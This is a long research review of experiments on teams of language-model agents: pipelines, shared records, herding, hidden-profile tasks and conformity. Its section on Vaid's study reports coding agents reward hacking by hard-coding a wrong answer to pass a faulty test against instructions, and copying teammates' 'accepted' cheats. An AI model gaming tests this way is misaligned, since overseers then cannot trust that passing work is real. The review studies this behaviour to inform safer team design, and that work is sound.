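The study's most quoted figures are its error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for a team with an orchestrator. The factors for debate and the hybrid are 7.8 and 5.1. A reader could easily take 17.2 to mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as a single agent. An earlier version of the study defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) describes the factors that way.

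The revised version distinguishes the factors of 17.2 and 4.4 from the ratio of task failure rates. The factors are estimated from the text of the agents' traces and are meant to measure how much errors compound as agents work. The ratio of task failure rates is only about 1.0 to 1.2 when averaged over the six benchmarks.

Simple arithmetic shows that 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failure rates here. Let p be the single agent's failure rate and q the team's. Since q cannot exceed 1,

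q / p ≤ 1 / p.

A team can fail 17.2 times as often as a single agent only if the single agent fails at most 1/17.2 of the time, or 5.8%. The single agent in this study failed 53.4% of the time on average, so no team's average failure rate could have been more than 1.87 times as high. The independent agents failed 63.0% of the time, a ratio of 1.18, and the team with an orchestrator failed 53.7% of the time, a ratio of 1.01. Even on PlanCraft, where the independent agents did worst, the ratio was only 1.9.

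Banu proves another limit for teams that divide a task into parts. Suppose each of n agents gets its own part wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and one error is enough to spoil the result. The team then fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np,

so it fails at most n times as often as a single agent. For the three agents in this study, the limit would be 3. With p = 0.1, three agents fail 27.1% of the time, or 2.7 times as often as one. A reviewer who catches half of the errors reduces this to 14.3%. Banu cites the published factors as support for the theorem's claim that a reviewer reduces failures, but warns against reading them as estimates of its quantities.

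More direct counts in the same study also show a much smaller effect. The independent agents' rate of factual errors was only 4.6% higher than the single agent's, while the three kinds of team whose agents communicated reduced the rate by an average of 22.7%. The rate of context omissions, in which an agent leaves out something already established, was 24.1% among independent agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. The orchestrator seems to have caught errors, but the independent agents made about as many as a single agent.

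The amplification factor by itself also did not predict how often a team succeeded. Each structure has one factor that applies to every model and benchmark, so the analysis had only five values, which makes any effect of amplification difficult to separate from other differences between the structures.

The independent agents did poorly partly because the aggregator neither took a vote nor compared answers, so it could not use one agent's correct answer to reject another's wrong one. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues instead ran several whole teams on the same task at once. Stopping early made the system up to 2.2 times faster with no loss of accuracy, and aggregating the teams' results led to more completed tasks. Encouraging the teams to make different plans brought no improvement over running them again.

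Kim and colleagues report that teams do badly at "sequential planning", by which they mean tasks like crafting in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. They did not test teams arranged in a fixed pipeline.

### A fixed order with every earlier output visible

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, tested agents that work in a fixed order, using invented business assignments such as planning a company's move to a new security system. A pilot experiment compared four ways of coordinating eight agents running on GPT-4.1-mini.

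| Name in the study | What an agent knows about the others when it chooses what to do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The completed outputs of all earlier agents | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | The role that the coordinator has assigned to it | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | The roles that the others intend to take | 0.510 |
| Shared | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

In the sequential version, each agent read everything its predecessors had written for the current task and then chose its own role. It could also decide to contribute nothing. Dochkina compares this to a sports draft, in which each team chooses a player knowing all the earlier picks.

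The name "shared" is misleading here because the shared memory held a history of roles from previous tasks, and the agents all decided at the same time without seeing each other's current work. They were much closer to independent parallel agents than to a team that posts its findings in a forum as it works. Dochkina attributes their low score of 0.503 to agents taking on the same role because they couldn't see what the others were doing. A live record of the agents' work might have prevented this, so the score is not evidence against using one.

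A language model judged each result on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, giving one to four points for each, and the score is the total divided by 16. The sequential teams averaged about 11.6 of the 16 points and the "shared" teams about 8. An agent that has read all the earlier work can fill gaps and avoid repetition, which may earn points for completeness and coherence even if it corrects no errors. Dochkina also acknowledges that the judge may favour long answers, and no human graders checked its scores.

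A larger test repeated part of the comparison with 16 agents, newer models and 120 tasks per model. The sequential teams again beat those with a coordinator, by 0.875 to 0.767 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.829 to 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2 and 0.800 to 0.713 with GLM-5. This makes their advantage over a coordinator fairly convincing for this kind of task and judge. The broadcast and "shared" results come only from the pilot, which used one small model. That model averaged 0.781 at the same two difficulty levels in another of the study's experiments, with 32 or 64 agents, so the pilot's scores depend on more than how the agents coordinated.

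The sequential teams need about as many model calls as those with a coordinator (16 compared with 17), but they take longer because their 16 agents work one after another. A coordinator can assign the roles in one step and let all the other agents work at the same time.

### Repairs and harms in a three-agent pipeline

Recording the answer after every step, rather than only the final score, shows which agents improved the work and which made it worse. Barrak (2025) did this in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor read it and gave its own, and a critic read both and gave the final one. All three could see the question, so the executor and critic could work out the answer themselves.

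Barrak counted a repair when an agent corrected a wrong answer, and a harm when it replaced the right answer with a wrong one. The pipelines combined GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight ways.

| Model and role | Repairs, as a share of questions | Harms, as a share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini as executor | 1.27% | 0.25% |
| Claude as executor | 10.01% | 0.25% |
| GPT-4o as executor | 2.28% | 1.33% |
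| Gemini as critic | 2.66% | 0.25% |
| Claude as critic | 3.04% | 1.90% |
| GPT-4o as critic | 5.20% | 0.89% |

The paper presents these rates as totals for all three of its question sets. But the percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions only if they come from just one set, AGIEval, which consists of exam questions. If they do, Claude as executor made 79 repairs and caused 2 harms in 789 questions.

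We can't tell from this table which model is the best executor, because an agent can only repair an answer that was wrong, so the repair rates depend on the agent before it. Judging by the planners' error counts, Claude as executor received about 160 wrong answers and repaired roughly half, while Gemini received about 74 and repaired 10. In two of its three pipelines, Gemini also checked a planner running on the same model, and a model is likely to repeat its own mistakes.

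A reviewer can also introduce errors that offset much of its benefit. Across 526 questions with Claude as critic, review corrected 16 wrong answers but made 10 correct answers wrong, a net gain of only six.

The last agent, the critic, could lower accuracy the most because the pipeline always used its answer. On programming questions, Gemini alone was right 99.2% of the time, but accuracy dropped to 71.7% in simple pipelines that began with Gemini and ended with GPT-4o.

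Barrak compared these simple pipelines with "accountable" ones, in which agents passed on their answers in a fixed format and a log recorded every step. With three Claude agents, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Barrak attributes such gains to the structured hand-off, but the Claude planner, which answered before any hand-off, was already right 96.1% of the time. The same model had scored 53.5% in the single-model test. The difference probably came from the instructions or how much space the model had to reason.

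The results on the logic questions support this explanation. Claude was 78.0% accurate as a planner, close to its 79.5% in the single-model test, and the accountable format changed the pipelines' accuracy by less than four percentage points.

Later agents sometimes improved accuracy. On the exam questions, GPT-4o was right about 60% of the time as a planner, while an accountable pipeline of three GPT-4o agents was right 77.2% of the time. Gemini, the strongest model, had little room to improve, and three Gemini agents in an accountable pipeline scored at most about one percentage point higher than Gemini alone on any of the three question sets.

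### Checking each piece before building on it

Yao, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* that agent teams often divide a task into subtasks and treat each output as reliable, although nobody knows the right answer while the team is working. Their system, SeqCV, works through the subtasks one at a time, with checks both within and between steps. Each new subtask builds on all the answers that have passed a check.

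SeqCV checks each short stretch of text and keeps it only if several different language models consistently support it. Otherwise it discards the text and splits the subtask into smaller ones. Yao and colleagues report accuracy up to 30% higher than that of existing agent systems. They also found that SeqCV got more useful work done in a given time than parallel pipelines, because it did not have to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly.

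The 30% figure is the best result rather than the average. SeqCV also differs from an ordinary team in its order of work, the information available at each step, its checks and its use of several models, so the overall gain can't be attributed to working in sequence alone. Checking for agreement between models could also let through a mistake they share or reject a correct fact given by only one model.

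Checking every step of a workflow is slow and expensive. *Sherlock*, a system for running agent workflows, therefore checks only the steps it identifies as most prone to error. Later steps start while a check is still running, and if the check fails, the system returns to the last output that passed. Accuracy was 18.3% higher on average than without checks, but that comparison doesn't show whether selective checks catch as many errors as checking every step.

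### One agent with the same reasoning budget

A team could be more accurate than a single agent just because it uses more computation. To control for this, Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens, the units of text a model produces while reasoning. The questions required several connected facts, and the agents answered from the model's own knowledge without searching.

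The single agent had the whole budget for one attempt. The main comparison was with a sequential pipeline. A planner split the question into ordered steps, each worker received an equal share of the budget and passed a message to the next, and an aggregator wrote the final answer from their results. Tran and Kiela also tested debate and three parallel arrangements.

| Structure | Average accuracy with 500 thinking tokens |
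|---|---|
| Single agent | 39.0% |
| Debate between two agents | 38.0% |
| Pipeline | 37.6% |
| Parallel agents with different roles | 36.5% |
| Parallel agents with different subtasks | 34.2% |
| Independent answers, with a judge choosing one | 31.0% |

These averages cover four models and two sets of questions. Independent answers are normally a strength, but dividing 500 tokens among several agents, as in the last row, leaves each with very little room to reason. The chosen answer can only be as good as the best of these short attempts.

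With a budget of 100 tokens, most teams did better than the single agent; debate scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. Tran and Kiela give this result little weight because the models produced almost no useful reasoning at that budget. At every larger budget they tested, the single agent was the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

The Gemini results are less reliable than the others. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.0% in the pipeline and 60.0% alone, both with a budget of 500 tokens. But Tran and Kiela found that the budget setting does not reliably control how much reasoning Gemini does. A single Gemini agent's visible reasoning stopped well short of the budget, and a team that called the model several times produced more visible reasoning. With the two open models, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, the single agent beat the pipeline in all four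 comparisons at 500 tokens, by about two to five percentage points.

These results fit the data processing argument, according to which hand-offs don't help when later agents can't gather new information. But in the financial tasks, the workers searched different sources, and each could find evidence the others had not seen. It is therefore consistent for a single agent to do better at answering from memory and for teams to do better at financial research.

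### Do the studies contradict each other?

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "sequential", which these studies use for quite different arrangements.

| Study | What is sequential | What a later agent can see | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | The task, in which each step depends on the last | Varies with the team | Every team did worse than one agent |
| Dochkina | Agents that choose their own roles in turn | All completed outputs | Best of the four ways of coordinating |
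| Barrak | Agents that answer the same question in turn | The question and all earlier answers | At most about one point above the best single model |
| Tran and Kiela | Workers that each solve one step | Messages from earlier steps | Slightly below one agent with the same budget |
| Yao and colleagues | Subtasks that the system works through in turn | All answers that have passed a check | Up to 30% more accurate than other agent systems |

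The studies also reached different results on orchestrators, but they tested different designs. In Kim and colleagues' study, the team with an orchestrator did best on financial analysis. The orchestrator read its workers' results and could assign more work over as many as five rounds. In Dochkina's study, the team with a coordinator came second to one that worked in a fixed order. The coordinator planned once, at the start, and the other agents then carried out their roles in parallel. It could not compare their results or ask for a correction, so its lower score is not evidence against an orchestrator that reviews the work.

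Two findings about which models benefit from a team also seem to conflict because they come from different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared teams with single agents and found that teams tend to help where a single agent does badly. Dochkina compared teams only with other teams and found that only strong models benefit from choosing their own roles. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams that chose their roles scored 0.594 and teams with fixed roles scored 0.574. With GLM-5, the scores were 0.519 and 0.574. A weak model could therefore gain from teamwork and still do best with assigned roles.

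For the same reason, Dochkina's results don't show that eight or sixteen agents in sequence do better than one agent with the same budget. The equal-budget experiment gives good reason to ask whether they do, although it used a different kind of task and pipeline.

The fixed order in Dochkina's experiment differs from the "shared" version in two ways. The agents work one after another, and they can read the finished work of the current task. Either difference could have raised the score. Dochkina proposes an arrangement that would help separate the two effects, in which agents work in parallel within a group and each new group reads everything the earlier groups have finished. If such teams scored as well as agents working one at a time, access to finished work would matter more than a strict order, and the team would finish sooner.

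## Experiments on what agents can see of each other's work

Comparisons of team structures usually changed what agents could see of each other's work together with their roles, order or budget. Several experiments from 2026 come closer to changing only what agents could see. In some, agents that read each other's work solved problems that isolated agents could not, but in others they copied a bad choice or overlooked the one fact that mattered.

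### A search for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives agents the realistic task of finding security flaws in open-source software, and compares agents that share a forum with agents that work independently. In the forum version, 45 agents received identical instructions to search 15 projects, and each had its own virtual machine. They could coordinate and review each other's findings on the forum, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. In the independent version, Anthropic assigned each agent a section of code to search. The main comparison used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

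| | Agents with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | about 102,000 | about 310,000 |
| Where they searched | Wherever they chose | Assigned parts of the core directories |

The agents with a forum found almost 13 times as many flaws as the independent agents, using about four times as many tokens. But roughly half of those flaws were outside the core directories, where the independent agents had not been told to look. Within the core directories, Anthropic judges the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw, and a rough calculation supports this. The forum team found flaws at a fairly constant rate, so after 6.5 million tokens it would have found about 64, about 32 of them in the core directories. The independent agents found 21 there with the same number of tokens. With one run of each method,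 that gap could be due to chance.

Much of the forum team's advantage may therefore come from its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find. Independent agents with the same freedom might also have found more flaws. The forum may have helped the team use that freedom well, since its agents built tools and specialised in particular types of flaw. The experiment changed both the forum and the freedom to choose where to search, so it cannot separate their effects.

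The forum team found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. Someone who wants to find as many flaws as possible could reasonably use both methods.

The task also suits a shared forum because agents don't depend on each other's results. An agent that overlooks a flaw doesn't harm another agent's search, and the arbiter can reject false reports.

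### The same number of agents, with and without communication

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of communicating agents with the same number of independent agents, using the same model and the same resources per agent. Team members shared a directory containing a message log, a list of approaches and their scores, and evidence against approaches that had failed. The teams had no orchestrator or assigned roles.

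One test used ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games in which the player has to discover the rules, the goal and the controls by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, and a group counted as solving a game if any of its agents completed every level. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Games solved, average over 25 games | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 1.4% | 2.2% |
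| Communicating team | 4.6% | 8.0% |
| Independent agents needed to match the team | 13 | 33 |

The gains came from a few games, and most games were too hard for either kind of group. On one game, none of 64 single agents succeeded, but 13 of 20 five-agent teams did. On another, a single agent succeeded 9.4% of the time. At that rate, at least one of three independent agents would succeed about 26% of the time, while communicating teams of three succeeded 90% of the time.

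A simplified calculation shows how sharing can have such a large effect. Suppose a game has six levels and an agent solves each one with probability 0.7.

- One agent completes the game with probability 0.7⁶, or 12%.
- At least one of five independent agents completes it with probability 1 − (1 − 0.7⁶)⁵, or 47%.
- If any agent's solution to a level immediately lets all five move on, the team completes the game with probability (1 − 0.3⁵)⁶, or 99%.

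An independent agent must solve every level itself, whereas a team needs only one member to solve each level. Voting at every step helped a long chain for a similar reason. The calculation assumes that agents fail independently and can recognise a correct solution. In these games they can recognise one because the next level appears.

Teams of communicating agents used almost twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, and did worse than them when token budgets were small. Five communicating agents sharing one agent's normal budget did worse than a single agent with the whole budget. With full budgets, however, matching a team's results with independent agents would have taken about four to five times as many tokens as the team used.

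In another test, agents wrote programs that pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In three hours, the best of 20 three-agent teams reached an average density of 94.5%, compared with 88.3% for the best of 60 single agents. One agent on the best team proposed placing each piece where it would touch the most filled cells, but its program was slow. A second agent read the proposal in the log and wrote a faster version, and a third improved the rule by also counting contact with the walls.

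Park and colleagues found that two communicating agents did better than one on a set of command-line tasks, but no better than two independent attempts. Feedback on these tasks may not reliably show which partial solution is better. The researchers conclude that agents need a clear measure of progress to decide whose work to adopt.

The teams' instructions also discouraged early agreement. Each agent had to declare a distinct approach and could adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better result. Even then, it had to keep at least one variation of its own. These rules protect the diversity that groups in Zollman's model can lose by sharing too soon. The results therefore support combining a shared record with such rules, and teams with an unrestricted record might do less well.

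*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports smaller and less consistent benefits from communication. At equal cost, four communicating agents scored 13% higher than four parallel agents on one optimisation task and slightly lower on another. The communicating agents' progress also levelled off. In one test, 30 more proposals from each of them improved the result by only 1.4%.

Agents may use a shared record even if nobody tells them it is shared. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a store that the instructions described as part of each agent's own workspace. Two of the tasks were halves of one calculation, so neither agent could finish without a number the other had worked out. With a shared store, both agents gave the correct answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of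 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment. This never happened when the agents had private stores with the same interface.

The agents also had to check their workspace at the right time. Abrahamsson and colleagues normally told them to check it again before submitting an answer. GPT-6 Astra agents read another agent's entry in all 50 runs with this instruction, but in only 1 of 50 without it. In the runs without it, the agents all checked at the start, when the workspace was empty, and most did not check again.

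### Popularity counts and early choices

Hashemi and colleagues tested what can happen when agents see only how popular each option is. Their experiment follows the 2006 Music Lab study, in which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let people sample and download unfamiliar songs. Some participants saw how often others had downloaded each song. The researchers divided these participants into eight "worlds", each with its own running counts, to see whether the same songs would become popular in every world.

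Hashemi and colleagues repeated the design with 13 language models and 48 newly generated songs, using titles and lyrics instead of audio. Each agent read all the titles, chose four songs, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. Agents acted one after another and had different ages, nationalities and musical tastes. For each model, the researchers created 17 worlds:

- one with 1,440 agents that saw no counts
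- eight with 720 agents each that saw the number of earlier recommendations, with the titles in random order
- eight with 720 agents each that saw the counts and a list with the most recommended songs first

The world without counts showed how the model's agents judged the songs independently. To measure how far the other worlds departed from it, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If song i receives a share qᵢ of the recommendations without counts and pᵢ with them, then

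D = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The value is zero when each song's share of the recommendations is the same with and without counts. It is about 0.37 when two songs each receive half of the recommendations without counts, but 90% and 10% with them.

Seeing counts changed the recommendations of all 13 models. On average, the models diverged about nine times as much as the human participants when titles were in random order and four times as much when popular songs came first. With popular songs first, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as much as humans.

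Early choices had a lasting effect. The researchers compared each song's share among the first 30 agents with its share among all later agents in the same world. They also compared song popularity between the worlds with counts and the world without them.

| Correlation when popular songs came first | First 30 agents and later agents | Worlds with and without counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.858 | 0.779 |
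| GPT-5 | 0.889 | 0.815 |
| GPT-4o | 0.792 | 0.673 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.118 |
| Humans | 0.723 | 0.557 |

The gap between the columns is better evidence of herding than a high figure in the middle column alone, because agents running on one model may like the same songs without influencing each other. For Gemma 3 4B, the first 30 agents almost completely determined which songs became popular, and independent judgement had little effect. The gap is small for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

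Human groups partly corrected their early mistakes. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, downloads matched independent judgement more closely in the second half than in the first. Some language-model worlds moved towards independent judgement and others moved away from it, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. Hashemi and colleagues note that a longer experiment might still have shown a correction.

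Models that scored higher on a general ability test diverged less. The rank correlation between ability and divergence was −0.85 when popular songs came first and −0.55 when the order was random. The best models of late 2026 are considerably stronger than any in the experiment, so they may herd less, but the stronger models tested did not reliably correct themselves.

The comparison with humans is only approximate. People listened to the songs and decided how many to sample, while agents read lyrics and always chose four. The human participants were also much more likely to pick whatever was at the top of a list. The task had no right answer, so departing from independent judgement was not necessarily an error.

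The two-step choice resembles research, in which agents often decide from a title or summary what to read in full. Even a good song could not get a recommendation if no agent opened it. Divergence fell when agents could read twelve songs instead of four. Counts can therefore bias a team by influencing what its agents read, even if every agent judges what it reads fairly.

### A forbidden shortcut in a shared record

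*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether coding agents copy a teammate's reward hacking, which is cheating by exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

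Agents in teams could open a file of their teammates' earlier code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, so it accepted cheats and rejected correct programs. In teams whose files held only code the agents had written, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Part of that difference could be because cheating is easier on some problems than others. Vaid therefore also planted cheats, so that agents worked on the same problems with and without a cheat in the file.

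| Share of agents that cheated | No cheat in the record | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

GPT-5.6 Luna often cheated even without an example, apparently because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

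Agents seem to copy a cheat both because it shows them a working method and because its label suggests that the method is allowed. When Vaid added a note to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. Rejecting bad work therefore gives limited protection if other agents can still read it. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

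Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than afterwards. When the record had no labels, a warning from an honest agent in the team chat reduced the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. In a later experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% when the record labelled the cheat as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When 64 planted honest agents posted warnings, the share ended at 12%. On a second problem, no agent copied the cheat, so the spread depended on the task.

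Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where the record contained an accepted cheat. Other models from the same company may behave differently. Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

These percentages do not estimate how often agents would copy a false fact. Copying the cheat let an agent pass a test that could not be passed honestly, whereas repeating a wrong freight figure gains it nothing. The experiment does show that agents may treat "accepted" as permission to break a rule they have just read. A team that labels entries in a shared file needs to be sure that its check measures what it is supposed to.

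### Facts that only one agent knows

The agents in these experiments often gave other agents' choices too much weight. Teams can also fail by giving too little weight to what only one member knows. Psychologists study this failure with hidden-profile tasks, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. Some facts are known to every member, and each member also holds some privately. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the team can identify the right one only by combining everything its members know.

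For example, suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. All four know three points in favour of Anna and one in favour of Ben. Each also knows one further point in Ben's favour that the others don't. If all the points are equally important, each agent's own information favours Anna by three points to two, but their combined information favours Ben by five to three.

If the agents vote independently here, all four choose Anna, which is the wrong choice. Sharing their answers makes things worse, because each agent sees that the other three agree with it. The agents can choose correctly only if they share their facts.

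Human groups often fail to do so. According to *Consilience* (2026), a 2012 meta-analysis found that groups discussed shared information much more than private information and were less likely to choose correctly than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Probability alone can make shared facts come up more often. If each of four people has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) of coming up, compared with 40% for a fact known to only one. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) adds that people are more likely to mention facts that support the option they already favour. In the hiring example, that would keep the points for Ben out of the discussion.

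*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) describes how to adapt such tasks for language models. A single agent must first solve the task with all the facts. If a group with the same facts divided among its members then fails, the problem is the group's communication rather than the model's ability to weigh the evidence.

Anthropic used this comparison in 400 discussions per model. Groups of four agents discussed decisions such as hiring or buying property and then voted between two options. A majority voted for the right option in about 85% of discussions among Claude Mythos 5 agents, but in only 17% to 36% of discussions among agents running on the other Claude models, which is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time.

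Anthropic compares the result to human groups, in which members never mention a private fact or do not press it once a consensus has formed. These problems need different remedies. If agents don't share their facts, a team could require each one to list what it knows before any agent proposes an answer. If they share the facts but the group ignores them, it needs a better way to weigh evidence against an apparent consensus.

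### Why more scepticism is not a general solution

Anthropic also tested agents with one dishonest source. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies would eventually contradict an honest report, but nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

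Newer models were better at handling a scout that lied. As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic compared the agents with a simple rule of accepting every report, and with another of ignoring the lying scout once two others had contradicted it.

If agents gave less weight to a lone report against the majority, a team would be harder for a liar to deceive but more likely to ignore a decisive fact. In the hiring task, for example, the agent that mentions a new point in Ben's favour is also alone in disagreeing with the majority.

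The trade-off can be written as a formula. Let h be the share of disagreements in which the lone source is right, and t the probability that a listener follows it. If t is the same whether the source is right or wrong, the listener's accuracy is

h·t + (1 − h)(1 − t).

When the lone source is right half the time, a listener that follows it equally often whether it is right or wrong will be 50% accurate, however often that is. To do better, the listener has to distinguish good reports from bad ones. If it follows a correct lone source 80% of the time and a wrong one only 20% of the time, its accuracy rises to 80%. Claude Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's tests, which suggests that it was better at telling good reports from bad ones, not just more or less trusting.

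Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, measured the same trade-off in 23 open models. Each model answered a question alone, then answered again after reading that four other models all disagreed with it. The researchers recorded how often it kept a correct answer, which they call resistance, and how often it replaced a wrong answer with the correct one, which they call receptivity.

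Researchers tested five prompts meant to make models less conformist while still answering immediately. The prompts that clearly increased resistance to wrong colleagues also reduced receptivity to right ones. The strongest, which asked the model to reflect on its answer, raised resistance by 7.9 percentage points on general-knowledge questions and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Such a prompt helps only if an agent is right while its colleagues are wrong at least about twice as often as the reverse.

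Asking the model to reason step by step before answering raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on subjects where it could work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics. The receptivity gain is uncertain and could be close to zero. On subjects that mainly required memory, reasoning made no clear difference to either. Hussain and Nielbo expect that letting agents look up a source or use a tool would help there, but they did not test this.

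### Messages, broadcasts and shared files

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways for agents to share information. They used 30 kinds of calculation, with the data divided among 2 to 100 agents. In a simple case, each agent has a list of numbers and every agent must report the largest number across all the lists. Harder tasks include sorting all the numbers, for which each agent may need data from every other agent.

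Agents could message chosen recipients, broadcast to everyone, or read and write shared files. Liu and colleagues did not assign roles or tell agents what to share.

| Average success rate | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | 38.9% | 20.3% | 10.5% |
| Broadcast | 40.4% | 14.4% | 4.5% |
| Shared files | 31.5% | 16.0% | 9.5% |

The paper says that shared files consistently did worse than broadcasting, but its figures show this only for DeepSeek. The other two models did better with shared files than with broadcasts and best with direct messages, so a designer has little reason to expect one channel to be best for every team. The choice of model made a much larger difference than the choice of channel.

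A single agent with all the data did much better than a team. With the data meant for two agents, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent succeeded on an average of 89% of tasks, ranging from 80% to 97% depending on difficulty. Pairs of GPT-OSS agents did much worse, though the paper reports their success rate inconsistently, as 34% in one table and an average of about 62% in another. With the data meant for fifty agents, the single agent solved 27% of the hardest tasks, while the teams solved none.

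Liu and colleagues examined 301 runs to see what went wrong. In 37% of them, an agent submitted its answer before it had enough information. In one such run with 100 agents, an agent answered after contacting only 28 of them. In 30% of runs the agents gave different final answers, and in 29% an agent received all the data but made a mistake in the calculation. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

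The agents usually found a sensible pattern of communication by themselves. When they needed the largest number, they sent their results to one agent, which compared them. On the hardest tasks, an informal leader like this received more data than it could handle, which made results worse. A shared record gives every agent access to the data, but some agent still has to determine when the data are complete and combine them correctly. In such tasks, a program could do much of this by tracking which agents have reported and doing the final calculation.

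All three models are open and well behind the best models of late 2026, which may be much better at combining data. The tasks also split up information that one agent could have held, at least when the teams were small. A real team has more to gain when the material is too large for one agent's context.

### Answers, counts and evidence

"Sharing results" can mean posting an answer, a count of how many agents support it, or the evidence behind it. An answer is short and easy to compare, but it doesn't show how much the agent knew. In the hiring example, the four answers in favour of Anna leave out four separate reasons to choose Ben.

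Counts can also cause problems because agents may misinterpret them. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, told agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post. If 2 of 10 had shared it, an agent did so at most 1% of the time. If 20 of 100 had, it did so 20% to 94% of the time, depending on the post, though the proportion was the same. If not sharing the post meant rejecting it, 80 rejections against 20 shares would be stronger evidence against the post than 8 against 2.

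The agents in the experiment ran on a small model, Mistral 7B, with instructions to maximise engagement, so the exact rates are weak evidence about research teams. Still, the results suggest that mistaking copied answers for independent ones could be a greater risk in large teams, where even a small share of the agents can produce a high count. Listing the separate sources behind a claim in the record would avoid this mistake better than counting its supporters.

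Adding a reason to an answer does not always help other agents catch errors, because a short argument can make a wrong answer more convincing without giving the reader a way to check it. When four colleagues gave a wrong answer without explanation, the models in Hussain and Nielbo's experiment switched to it on 22.8% of the general-knowledge questions they had first answered correctly. A one-line reason raised this to 24.9%. When the colleagues expressed great certainty, the rate was 18.6%, so the models did not simply follow the most confident speaker.

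Evidence is most useful when the agent reading it can test it. Agents on the packing teams could run a teammate's program and see its score, which made it fairly safe to build on that program. But a test result can mislead if the test is faulty, as in Vaid's experiment. Vaid suggests labelling code as accepted only after it has passed further tests that the agents cannot see.

One run of the shared-store experiment shows that whether an agent can catch an error depends on whether it can check what it reads. Two agents with unrelated tasks happened to save their results under the same name, so the second agent's 77 replaced the first agent's 52. When the first agent looked again, it recognised that 77 was wrong for its task and submitted 52. In the same run, the two agents that each had half of one calculation read numbers they could not work out themselves. Both numbers were correct, but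 neither agent could have detected an error in the number it read.

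## Experiments on reaching agreement

Agents that have read each other's work still have to settle on one answer. A program can apply a fixed rule to their answers, or the agents can keep talking until they agree. Engineers faced the same problem decades earlier with computers that hold copies of one record and have to agree on its contents even when some of them fail.

### What consensus means in distributed computing

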